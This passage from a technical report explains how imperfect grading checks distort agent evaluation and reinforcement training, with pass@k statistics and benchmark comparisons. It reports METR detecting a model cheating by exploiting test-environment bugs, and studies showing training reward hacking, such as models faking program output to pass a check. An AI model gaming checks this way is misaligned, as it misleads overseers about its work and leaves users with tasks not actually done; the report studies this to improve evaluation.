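Even the strictest of the three checks would pass two thirds of the failed attempts. If it also passed all 41,827 successful attempts, only 44% of the attempts it passed would be successful.

In the database comparison, 77.6% of the failures had a wrong value in at least one field, 25.4% lacked a required change, and 43.3% included a change the agent should not have made. A weaker check that looked only for the required refund would miss those extra changes.

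These figures assume that the database comparison is correct. It is probably wrong sometimes, but its errors would have to be extremely common to explain such large gaps. With real customers, though, a company often has only the weaker signals.

### When the definition of success decides the result

Disagreement about what counts as success can affect an evaluation's result more than the model's behavior does. In an evaluation published in June, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a 50% success rate. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids.

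Counting those attempts as failures, which is METR's usual rule, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, partly because it left no data for several long tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same attempts.

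METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Its usual rule is still the most sensible for someone who wants the work done, since an attempt that cheated hasn't done the task. But the rule relies on detecting cheating, and detection is itself a check that can miss cases or flag honest work. A company testing a booking agent should settle the equivalent questions before it sees any scores. It might decide, for example, that a correct refund counts as a failure if the agent skipped a required confirmation.

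### How training enlarges a false accept

A false accept raises a score in testing, and in training it also changes the model. When the agent succeeds 2% of the time, the example check accepts 6.7% of attempts, so the average grade is 0.067. A right attempt passes 90% of the time, so its expected grade is 0.9, which is 0.833 above the average.

If false accepts happen at random, a wrong attempt has an expected grade of 0.05, which is 0.017 below the average. Training then discourages wrong attempts as a group, even though most of the passes are wrong. But suppose the false accepts all come from one habit, such as closing tickets without issuing the refund, and the check passes that habit every time. Each of those attempts scores 0.933 above the average, a larger margin than right attempts get on average. There are also more of them, 49 in every 1,000 attempts compared with 20 right ones.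 Training makes the habit more frequent, so a small fault in the check leads to reward hacking, and the false-accept rate rises even though the check hasn't changed.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding faults to a perfect check. They trained models with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters on long sums of decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because they knew every correct answer, they could track the models' actual accuracy throughout training as well as the grades from the faulty check.

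Random errors mostly just slowed learning. A check that rejected right answers in a certain format had a similar effect, because the models stopped using that format and then learned normally. Systematic false accepts did more damage. When the check accepted answers that were merely close, its false-accept rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps. Almost every attempt then passed, so the groups of attempts gave the models little to learn from, and their true success rate levelled off below the rate they reached with a perfect check.

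In other runs, the check accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report final success rates of 85.6% with a perfect check, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". The models could open with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly. To include "python", they learned to write something that looked like a computer program and then make up its output. The "python" check was so harmful because the behaviour it rewarded interfered with the task.

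The false-accept rate before training did not predict these outcomes, and training could collapse even when the rate started very low. In one comparison, a check that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer caused a collapse, while a check that accepted them on both sides, and so made more errors, caused only a plateau. This is probably because the model can pass the one-sided check more often by aiming toward the side where near misses are accepted, while the right answer is still the safest target when they are accepted on both sides.

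A false accept can cause this kind of damage only if the model can produce the wrong answer that the check accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Zhang in which incomplete code tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed success on separate problems. The share of false accepts did not grow over 800 steps. In Egashira and colleagues' setting, a fault that occurred only half the time also did not spread.

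### How much error training tolerates

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold for checks whose errors are random. Training improves the model if a is greater than b, makes no progress if they are equal, and makes the model worse if b is greater. The success rate doesn't affect whether training helps or harms the model, so a check can be good enough for training even when most of the results it accepts are wrong.

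The success rate does affect the speed of learning. In the paper's simplified model, the share of wrong attempts, w, falls at a rate proportional to (a − b) · w²(1 − w)² / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the grades. With the example check, learning starts about 40 times more slowly at a 2% success rate than at 20%. With a perfect check, it would start about 23 times more slowly.

Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python code and found the same threshold. Their theory predicts that random errors delay learning without lowering the final result. In practice, training has a limited budget, so a delay can leave the model worse when the budget runs out. Gupta and Joshi report that when a − b was 0.3, the model reached 16.0% if most errors were false rejects and 14.6% if most were false accepts, compared with 20.8% for a perfect check.

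Other experiments suggest that training can tolerate far more error, but how much seems to depend on the model and on how the errors are distributed. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues, who reversed the verdicts on 40% of the questions while training a Qwen model. It still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed 30%, even though the check still accepted right answers far more often than wrong ones. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing all the verdicts in up to 15% of groups did little harm, while reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

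The high tolerance of Qwen models may have little to do with the check. Shao and colleagues gave a maths version of Qwen random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. One possible explanation is that the model had seen the problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so their tolerance figures are a weak guide to other models.

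In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found another problem with the optimistic results. Some training data that researchers had described as 100% wrong contained correct answers. After removing the correct answers, they found that models trained on wrong answers did 8–10% worse in maths than models trained on correct ones. On a task that turns questions into database queries, real mistakes by human annotators lowered accuracy by 5–12%. Unlike random errors, wrong answer keys of this kind cause the check to make the same mistake every time the model attempts the question.

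A developer who knows a check's error rates can partly correct for its errors during training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two corrections, one of which needs only the false-reject rate. They estimate that rate by sending some rejected answers to a second check. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checks. The correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys, and nobody has tested it against a false accept that a model can learn to exploit.

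For that kind of fault, even frequent use of a perfect check may not be enough. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect check at every tenth step, training was delayed instead of reaching a plateau. Preventing a collapse took a perfect check at every second step, and even then the models kept producing the rewarded word. Repairing the check is a better plan when the company can find the fault.

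Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how check errors affect the training of agents that use tools, so the tolerance figures from maths and code don't establish a safe error rate for the booking agent. They recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own attempts at the start and end of training. Measuring in between also makes sense, since some of the faults in the decimal sums took over within 50 steps. Staff who grade 60 randomly chosen passes at each stage have about a 95% chance of seeing a bad habit that accounts for 5% of passes. They should pause training if the check's pass rate keeps rising but the share of attempts they judge right does not.

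## Training on the check and its effect on consistency

Once the company trusts its check, it can train the agent. The usual method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of RLVR that DeepSeek published in 2024. Li and colleagues used it to train models on business tasks like the booking change.

### One training step

Suppose the booking agent is already good at moving reservations that carry a change fee. One training step on such a task works like this:

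1. The agent attempts the task eight times. The check grades seven attempts 1 and the eighth 0, because there the agent moved the reservation without charging the fee.
2. The training software subtracts the group's mean grade, 7/8 or 0.875, which puts each pass at +0.125 and the failure at −0.875.
3. The software divides these by the standard deviation of the eight grades, √(0.875 × 0.125), or about 0.331. Each pass ends up with a weight of +0.38 and the failure with −2.65.
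4. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make each attempt more or less likely, in proportion to its weight.

The update follows (1/8) · Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ), where Aᵢ is the weight of attempt i and π(yᵢ) is the probability the model gives to everything it wrote in that attempt. The term ∇ log π(yᵢ) gives the direction of change in the model's internal numbers that raises log π(yᵢ) fastest. Most versions also limit how far one update can shift a probability.

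The weights depend only on how many of the eight attempts pass:

| Passes in the group | Weight of each pass | Weight of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | (none) |

The weights in a group always add up to zero. If all eight attempts begin by looking up the reservation in the same way, the seven small positive weights on that step cancel the one large negative weight, so the update mostly affects the steps where the failed attempt differed from the others. But the weight of −2.65 applies to every word of the failed attempt, including words that didn't cause the failure. If the agent took an unusual but correct route before leaving out the fee, the update discourages that route too. These unintended effects average out only over many groups.

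### Why the last failures are hard to train away

In a group with seven passes, the failure carries seven times the weight of each pass. This would make GRPO good at removing rare failures if they turned up often enough. But a group with eight passes teaches the model nothing, and as the agent improves, most groups look like that:

| Success rate | Groups of 8 with no failure | Attempts per useful group | Chance of 20 passes in a row |
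|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5.8% | 8.5 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 43.0% | 14 | 12.2% |
| 95% | 66.3% | 24 | 35.8% |
| 99% | 92.3% | 104 | 81.8% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 1,004 | 98.0% |

An agent that passes 99% of the time produces as few useful groups for training as one that passes 1% of the time. The weights, averaged over all groups, are about an eighth as large at a 99% pass rate as at 90%. But a hotel has the most to gain in this range, because the chance of 20 passes in a row rises from 12% at a 90% pass rate to 82% at 99%.

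Developers often remove tasks that the model nearly always passes, because attempts at them mostly waste computing time. Li and colleagues dropped tasks with an estimated success rate of 90% or more. A short trial can make it look as if a model has mastered a task when it hasn't. An agent with a true success rate of 95% passes eight attempts in a row about two thirds of the time, but in 20 attempts it has a 64% chance of failing at least once.

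Mistakes by the check also do more harm when the agent's success rate is already high. The earlier example check accepts 90% of right results and 5% of wrong ones. If the agent succeeds 99% of the time, 1,000 attempts include 990 right results, of which the check rejects 99, and ten wrong ones, of which it rejects nine or ten. About 91% of the failing grades are therefore mistakes, and each can put a large negative weight on correct behaviour. False accepts matter more on hard tasks, but when the agent succeeds nearly every time, the company should reduce false rejects first.

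### What the average grade leaves out

On each task, this kind of training tries to raise the expected grade of an attempt. With a pass/fail check, the expected grade is pass@1. (Dividing by the standard deviation shifts some emphasis between tasks, but the target is still the single attempt.)

For one task, the choice between pass@1 and pass^k makes no difference, because anything that raises the success rate p also raises p^k. It matters when training can improve some tasks and not others. Suppose the agent has ten kinds of booking request. It passes five of them 90% of the time and never passes the other five. There are two ways to raise pass@1 by five percentage points:

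- Raise one of the failing requests from 0% to 50%. Pass^20 stays practically where it was, because 20 passes in a row at 50% almost never happen.
- Raise all five of the better requests from 90% to 100%. Pass^20 goes from 6% to 50%.

The hotel would much prefer the second, but the average grade is the same. Training therefore produces whichever improvement comes more easily, and progress above 90% is slow because failures are scarce. The average grade that developers watch can keep rising for a long time while few of the agent's tasks become dependable.

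### What training adds to the model

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it succeed more often on those it could already solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after training on six maths benchmarks, mainly using Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. They tested other models on coding and on maths with pictures.

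The trained models solved more problems than the base models when each had one attempt per problem, or a few. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition paper, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems at least once. After training, it solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

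Yue and colleagues also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through a training run on 2,000 competition problems, with 821 similar problems kept aside:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

They interpret results like these as evidence that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently but narrows the range of problems it can solve. To test whether less varied output alone explains the narrowing, they made a trained model's word choices as random as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems when both had many attempts at each one. Training a model to imitate a stronger one raised scores at every number of attempts, which fits the use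 of demonstrations to give a model its first successes.

A company that needs reliability mostly wants the agent to solve the same problems more often. Suppose training raises the agent's success rate on a booking change from 20% to 80%. With 256 attempts, either version would almost certainly pass at least once, so pass@256 shows no gain. But the chance of five passes in a row rises from 0.03% to 33%. The losses in pass@k at large k would do a hotel little direct harm, since the agent gets only one attempt at a live booking.

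The later training carried over only slightly to new problems. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the new ones. Much of the extra consistency applied only to problems the model had practised, so a company should judge its agent on tasks that it keeps out of training.

Training made the model more consistent in both its successes and its failures. On Minerva, it moved many problems to success rates near 100%, but it also increased the number that the model never solved. Staff can take over requests that always fail, but further training is unlikely to fix them.

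The results also suggest that models are still far from consistent after training. The base model solved 69.1% of the new problems at least once in 256 attempts, but after 150 steps of GRPO, pass@1 on those problems was only 25.1%. The gap between the base model's pass@256 and the trained model's pass@1 stayed above 40 points with all five other training algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried. If a model could reliably solve the problems it now solves only occasionally, its pass@1 would more than double without any new ability.

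### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Some of those occasional successes may be luck. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) make this the main point of their reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They argue that pass@k overstates the ability of base models, which often reach a right answer through wrong or incomplete reasoning.

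Their own measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the pass@k formula but counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT) are right. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so an 8-billion-parameter language model judged each one several times. The researchers compared three rules for combining its verdicts, which accepted a solution if any, most or all of them were favourable. They also read some of the hardest cases themselves.

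Wen and colleagues applied the measure to Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as in the earlier study. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, where the base model also soon found properly reasoned solutions. It had no advantage on Minerva, which Wen and colleagues attributed to the training data containing only maths problems with whole-number answers.

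Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems that their models had solved. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and for five of six from AIME 2024. These are small samples from small models, while the rival evidence comes from one pair of larger models and relies on an automated judge. Coding should be a better test, since a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck, but the evidence there conflicts. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover as in maths, while Wen and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues in which a trained model kept its lead. Whether RLVR adds new abilities probably depends on the model, the training data and the length of training, and neither side has separated the effects of these factors.

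The booking agent is closer to the coding case, because it is very unlikely to get every database record right by chance. It can still pass the check if it grants a refund only because the customer insists, as long as the policy happens to allow the refund. The same habit will fail when the policy forbids the refund, so training makes the agent reliable only if it favours following the policy over giving in to the customer.

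Wen and colleagues show when this should happen. Let α be the chance that an attempt with right reasoning passes, β the chance that one with wrong reasoning passes, c the current share of attempts with right reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the grades. With large groups, the average weight is (1 − c)(α − β)/σ on right reasoning and −c(α − β)/σ on wrong reasoning. Suppose the agent applies the policy properly in 30% of attempts, and passes 90% of those and 20% of the rest. The average weights are then +1.00 and −0.43, so training favours proper reasoning even though the check doesn't assess it.

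This result depends on α being larger than β. If a shortcut passes more often than careful work, the signs reverse and training reinforces the shortcut, as in reward hacking. Even when the signs are right, the reasoning can stop improving while flaws remain. Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training and had the judge read solutions during training. Correct reasoning became more common from the first steps. But after 180 steps, when the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, a substantial share of the correct answers still came with flawed reasoning. At that point almost every group contains only passes, so further training does little to correct the flaws. Some of them would probably show up under changed conditions.

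### Where the change happens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead edited a base model's output as it was being generated. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, and a copy they had trained with GRPO, which had raised pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%.

In their main experiment, the researchers had both models rank the possible next tokens (words or parts of words) at every step. When both models ranked the same token first, the base model continued. When their top-ranked tokens differed, the researchers inserted the trained model's. They replaced only about 4% of tokens, and pass@1 rose to 18.4%. This recovered 90.5% of the gain from training, with a 95% interval from 77% to 109%.

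They then tried to find out which replacements mattered:

| What the researchers changed in the base model's output | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% |
| Made every solution begin with "Alright", as the trained model's do | 13.2% |
| The same, and used the base model's own favourite wherever the two models disagreed | 14.7% |
| Used the trained model's favourite wherever the two models disagreed | 18.4% |
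| Inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5% |

The opening word alone recovered 35% of the gain, and later choices recovered more. The base model's own most likely words in the same places helped much less, so the benefit didn't come only from making word choice less random. The trained model often writes "Wait" before it rechecks something, but inserting the word by rule cut the base model's success rate by more than half. In a sample of solutions that the replacements had corrected, about three quarters of the replaced tokens were ordinary words, and "Wait" and similar words made up under 3%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training may improve a model's ability to detect when its reasoning has gone wrong, though they did not test this directly.

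Small changes can redirect a whole solution, because the model continues from the text already written. Replacing 4% of tokens nearly doubled the length of the base model's solutions, making them about as long as the trained model's. The experiments covered only maths, so it is a guess that agents behave similarly. For example, the agent handling the complaint about the late stand mixer went wrong only when it marked the ticket as solved. If single choices like this often cause failures, GRPO is an imprecise way to remove them, because it gives every word of an attempt the same weight.

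The trained model also began its solutions in far fewer ways than the base model. Its lead over the base model disappeared at 256 attempts, where it solved 61.4% of the problems and the base model solved 61.6%. This matches the crossover that Yue and colleagues found. With replacements, the base model solved 67.5% at 256 attempts, while its pass@1 stayed close to the trained model's. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, and its lead over the base model without replacements falls just short of significance. Much of the gain in consistency therefore doesn't require the full loss of variety. The replacement method has little practical use because it runs two models at every step.

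### Consistency without a check

A model can become more consistent without any training. Power sampling, which Zhang and colleagues tested for comparison, favours solutions the model was already likely to produce. It is designed to draw whole solutions with probabilities proportional to the fourth power of the originals. If a model produces one solution 60% of the time and another 40%, the fourth powers are 0.1296 and 0.0256, so the first solution now appears 84% of the time. This raises the success rate if the first solution is correct, but if only the second is correct, the success rate falls from 40% to 16%.

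On MATH-500, power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base's pass rate per attempt (pass@1) from 71.1% to 73.5%. The number of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts fell slightly, from 408 to 400, so the gain came from more consistently solving problems it could already solve. On the much harder AIME problems, power sampling brought no consistent gain, and 22.4% of solutions ended without an answer, compared with 12.2% without it.

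RLVR has an advantage here because it favours answers that pass the check. It can make a right answer more likely even if the model gives it only 10% of the time, as long as that answer sometimes appears in a group. The drawback is that it also makes wrong answers more likely if the check accepts them.

### Training on business tasks

Maths problems involve no customers and no databases, so the training runs by Li and colleagues are closer to the booking agent. They trained three models on tasks that don't appear among the 507 in the benchmark, and chose those tasks by how often the untrained model passed them:

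| Estimated success rate | Band | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Under 8% | Too hard | None |
| 8% to under 40% | Hard | All three runs |
| 40% to under 60% | Medium | All three runs |
| 60% to under 90% | Easy | Largest run only |
| 90% and over | Too easy | None |

The estimates come from trial attempts and a formula that allows for chance. For k passes in n attempts, the formula models the true success rate with a Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½) distribution and assigns the task to the band that contains most of the probability. With eight attempts, for example, eight passes would put a task in "too easy" and seven would put it in "easy". For the largest run, the researchers also used GPT-5.4 to test whether candidate tasks were solvable.

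The largest run updated all of the model's internal numbers. The other two used LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the rest alone. Each run drew on fewer than 200 tasks:

| Model | Method | Training tasks | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Full | 187 | 51.70% | 60.78% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | LoRA | 168 | 32.94% | 53.17% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | LoRA | 157 | 5.65% | 13.33% |

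These gains are on new tasks, with a different language model playing the customer than in training. In the largest run, the model improved in all five business domains. The gain was 14.5 points in the bank's staff support and 9.3 in hotel bookings, but only 3.9 in retail, where the model had started highest. Because the runs differed in model, method and choice of tasks, the larger gain for Qwen3.6-27B doesn't show that LoRA works better.

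The trained Qwen3.8-27B slightly outscored GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, which had a pass@1 of 58.31%, but this doesn't show that it is as dependable. Astra passed all 20 attempts on 231 of the 507 tasks, while Kimi-K3, with nearly the same pass@1, did so on only 68. Qwen3.8-27B did so on 38 before training. Li and colleagues' main table of repeated attempts doesn't include pass^20, the benchmark's most demanding measure of consistency, for the trained versions, so it doesn't show how training affected that measure.

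Their published figures do allow an estimate for two attempts. Averaged over tasks, p² equals the square of the average success rate plus the variance between tasks, which can be calculated from the reported standard errors. Estimated this way, pass^2 for Qwen3.8-27B rose from about 38% to about 51%. About ten points of the rise come from the higher average, and the other two or so come from success rates on individual tasks moving towards 0% or 100%. The consistency score (2p − 1)² rose from roughly 0.5 to 0.6.

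So training made the agent somewhat more consistent as well as more successful. But consistency over two attempts is weak evidence of consistency over 20, because a task with a 90% success rate contributes 0.81 to pass^2 and only 0.12 to pass^20. Training also left out tasks the agent already passed at least 90% of the time, so the agent got no practice on the tasks it was closest to doing dependably.

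### Aiming training at consistency

The most common remedy for groups without a signal is to discard them and sample new ones until the batch is full. DAPO does this, and so did the largest run by Li and colleagues. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, DAPO needed about three to six times as many attempts per batch as the others. It had the highest pass@1 on the training problems, at 31.4% compared with 26.1% for GRPO. On new problems, DAPO reached 26.5% and GRPO 25.1%, while three of the other algorithms did slightly better than DAPO. The models started at a success rate of about 10%, so most of the discarded groups probably contained no passes. For an agent that succeeds 99% of the time, the software would have to sample about 13 groups for each one it kept.

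Larger groups don't make failures more frequent. An agent with a 99% success rate fails once in 100 attempts on average, however the software groups them. When Yue and colleagues raised the group size from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

Returning to tasks that have recently failed can save much more, if the failures are concentrated. Suppose an agent passes 99% of its attempts at 100 booking tasks, always passing 95 of them and passing the other five 80% of the time. Only about 4% of groups contain a failure if the software picks tasks at random, compared with 83% if it picks only from those five. Finding these tasks requires a record of every task's results, including the tasks that a filter would have dropped. If the agent instead passes all 100 tasks 99% of the time, no tasks stand out, and the company has to provoke failures with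 harder versions, such as ones with a longer policy or a vaguer request. These also help show what the agent still gets wrong.

A developer can also change the target itself. If an agent's success rate on a task is p, pass^k is p^k, and a small improvement in p raises it k · p^(k−1) times as much. For pass@k the factor is k · (1 − p)^(k−1). With k = 8, the three targets value the same small improvement very differently:

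| Current success rate | Pass@1 | Pass^8 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.0000008 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.8 | 0.0000008 |
| 99% | 1 | 7.5 | Practically 0 |

In theory, training for pass@8 encourages first successes, but Qu and colleagues found that a target of this kind did slightly worse than the ordinary one on hard maths problems. It would also give a booking task almost no weight long before the agent became reliable at it. Training for pass^8 puts nearly all the weight on tasks the agent almost always passes and almost none on those it rarely passes, so it would make sense only after ordinary training has raised the agent's success rate. These weights are calculated and don't show how well such training works in practice. Training for pass^8 would also still need failures to learn from, because it changes how much they count, not how often they occur.

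Penalising varied outcomes can backfire, though it looks more direct. The consistency score (2p − 1)² also rewards constant failure, so an agent whose success rate p is below 50% can raise its score by failing more often. Suppose a developer multiplies the score by a factor λ and adds it to the ordinary grade, so that the agent's target is p + λ(2p − 1)². The slope of this target is 1 + 4λ(2p − 1), which is lowest at p = 0, where it equals 1 − 4λ. If λ is below 0.25, succeeding more often always raises the target. If λ is larger, the agent can raise the target on its weakest tasks by failing them more often.

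## Measuring success over repeated attempts

Training can raise an agent's average success rate while leaving it unreliable on most of its tasks. A company has to run each test task many times and record each task's results separately to find out whether this has happened.

### Two estimates of pass^k

The formula for pass@k given earlier is the standard one, but researchers estimate pass^k, the chance that all k attempts pass, in two ways. If an agent passed c of n recorded attempts at a task, the estimates are:

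- Unbiased: C(c, k) / C(n, k)
- Plug-in: (c / n)^k

The unbiased formula, from *τ-bench*, looks only at sets of k different attempts. The plug-in formula, which Li and colleagues use, works as if someone drew an attempt from the record k times and put it back after each draw, so the same pass can count more than once. For the booking change that passed 14 times in 20, the two give these results:

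| Attempts (k) | Unbiased pass^k | Plug-in pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 31.9% | 34.3% |
| 5 | 12.9% | 16.8% |
| 20 | 0% | 0.08% |

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that the plug-in estimate is too high on average. The error can be large when k is close to n. For example, an agent with a true success rate of 95% has a 35.8% chance of passing 20 times in a row. Over many separate batches of 20 attempts, the unbiased estimates of pass^20 would average 35.8%, while the plug-in estimates would average 51.9%. This happens because, when the observed pass rate is raised to a high power, an extra pass increases the result more than an extra failure decreases it. The plug-in estimate is 36% for a batch with 19 passes, 100% for one with 20, and 12% for one with 18.

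The unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k passes, but this weakness matters less in an average over hundreds of tasks. When k equals n, that average is the share of tasks that the agent passed every time. The plug-in estimate varies less from one batch to the next, but Milletarì and Kundu point out that this doesn't make it more accurate, because a standard error doesn't include the bias.

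### Two agents with nearly the same average

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, a model whose developer publishes its internal numbers, have almost the same pass@1 on Thinkingbox-Bench. Their results on individual tasks are very different:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 58.31% | 57.37% |
| Tasks passed 20 times in 20 | 231 | 68 |
| Tasks passed 1 to 19 times | 129 | 408 |
| Tasks never passed | 147 | 31 |
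| Tasks passed at least once (pass@20) | 71.0% | 93.9% |

On the tasks that each model passes only some of the time, Astra succeeds in about 50% of attempts and Kimi-K3 in about 55%. The models differ mainly in how many tasks fall into this group.

About 70% of Astra's failed attempts come from the 147 tasks it never passed, so a company could use testing to find most of the agent's failures in advance and send those kinds of request to staff. Someone would have to recognise these requests when they arrive, though, and real requests only resemble the test tasks. The company would also need to review the agent's work on requests like the 129 mixed tasks.

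Sorting requests would help much less with Kimi-K3, because only 14% of its failed attempts came from tasks it never passed. It failed at least once on 439 of the 507 tasks, so staff would have to check its work on most tasks.

Kimi-K3 is the better choice when someone can compare several attempts and keep a good one. A hotel could do this for a draft itinerary, but not for charges to a guest's card. Kimi-K3 also has many tasks that it solves on some attempts and fails on others, which provide more signal for training. But Milletarì and Kundu warn that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model can do after training.

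Choosing an agent by its average pass rate can lead to the wrong choice. GPT-5.4 has a pass@1 of 65.4%, seven percentage points above Astra's, but it passed only 128 tasks every time. Claude Opus 5 is first on both measures, with a pass@1 of 66.5% and 241 tasks passed every time.

A hotel can't choose a model from these overall figures alone. On the 104 hotel tasks, GPT-5.4 has the highest pass@1 at 68.1%, followed by Kimi-K3 at 61.8%, Astra at 55.9% and Opus 5 at 50.0%. The hotel should count each model's perfect and failed tasks on work like its own.

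### Why raising the average to a power gives the wrong answer

Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 46.89% for Astra. This is more than 20,000 times as high as the estimate from raising Astra's average success rate to the 20th power, which gives 0.583^20, or about 0.002%.

The calculation would be right if Astra had a 58.3% chance of success on every task. But tasks differ in difficulty, and an agent's success rate can be near 100% on some and near 0% on others. The agent described earlier always passes the same seven of ten booking tasks, so its pass@1 and pass^20 are both 70%, but raising 70% to the 20th power gives 0.08%.

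The correct method is to estimate pass^k for each task and then average. Averaging the success rates before raising them to the power k gives a lower figure, unless all the tasks are equally hard or k is 1. The same mistake makes pass@k too high. Astra's average success rate of 58.3% would give a pass@20 of 1 − (1 − 0.583)^20, or practically 100%, but Astra passed only 71.0% of the tasks at least once.

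Pass@1 alone therefore gives very little information about repeated success. For an agent with an average pass@1 of 58.3%, pass^20 could be anywhere from 0.002%, if all tasks are equally hard, to 58.3%, if the agent always passes some tasks and always fails the rest.

### Reading the published counts

The pass^20 figures that Li and colleagues report are not fully comparable with each other. They state that they use the plug-in formula, which gives some credit for tasks with 18 or 19 passes:

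| Model | Reported pass^20 | Share of tasks passed 20 times in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.53% | 47.5% (241 tasks) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.89% | 45.6% (231) |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.62% | 25.2% (128) |
| Kimi-K3 | 17.60% | 13.4% (68) |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.72% | 0% (0) |

Opus 5's reported figure most likely comes from the unbiased formula, because it equals the share of perfect tasks. A single task with 19 passes would have raised the plug-in estimate to 47.6%, and it would be surprising if none of Opus 5's 160 mixed tasks had that many. The reported gap between Opus 5 and Astra is 0.6 points, but the gap in perfect tasks is 2.0 points. The counts of perfect tasks are the better comparison because they don't depend on the choice of formula.

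The counts also depend on how the researchers ran the models. They set reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts, to medium for models that have the setting. They also capped each response at 4,096 tokens for models accessed through Microsoft's cloud service, including Astra and Kimi-K3. If Astra could reason for longer, it might pass some of the 147 tasks, and its consistency could also change.

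System errors count as failures, and this affects pass^20 much more than pass@1. If 1% of attempts ended in a system error, an otherwise perfect agent would score 99% on pass@1 but only about 82% on pass^20, since 0.99^20 is 0.818. A company should rerun those attempts if it wants to measure the model, but count them if it wants to know what customers will experience, provided its own system would fail about as often.

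The simulated customer's wording also varies between attempts, and the customer may have caused some of the failures. Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 of the customer's follow-up messages for invented or contradictory facts that could affect the task. The models flagged 6.3%. Two people then reviewed 60 flagged and 60 unflagged messages. They confirmed only about half of the flags but agreed with the models on all 60 unflagged messages, so the real share may be nearer 3%.

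The share of flagged messages varied by agent, from 0.4% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 23.9% with GPT-5.2. Before treating a task with 19 passes as unreliable, the company should read the failed conversation.

### How many attempts a claim needs

Passing 20 out of 20 attempts supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that an agent's true success rate is at least 86%, but not that it is at least 99%. An agent with a true success rate of 86% would pass 20 times in a row about 5% of the time.

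To support a success rate of r with 95% confidence and no failures, a company needs n attempts such that r^n is at most 0.05:

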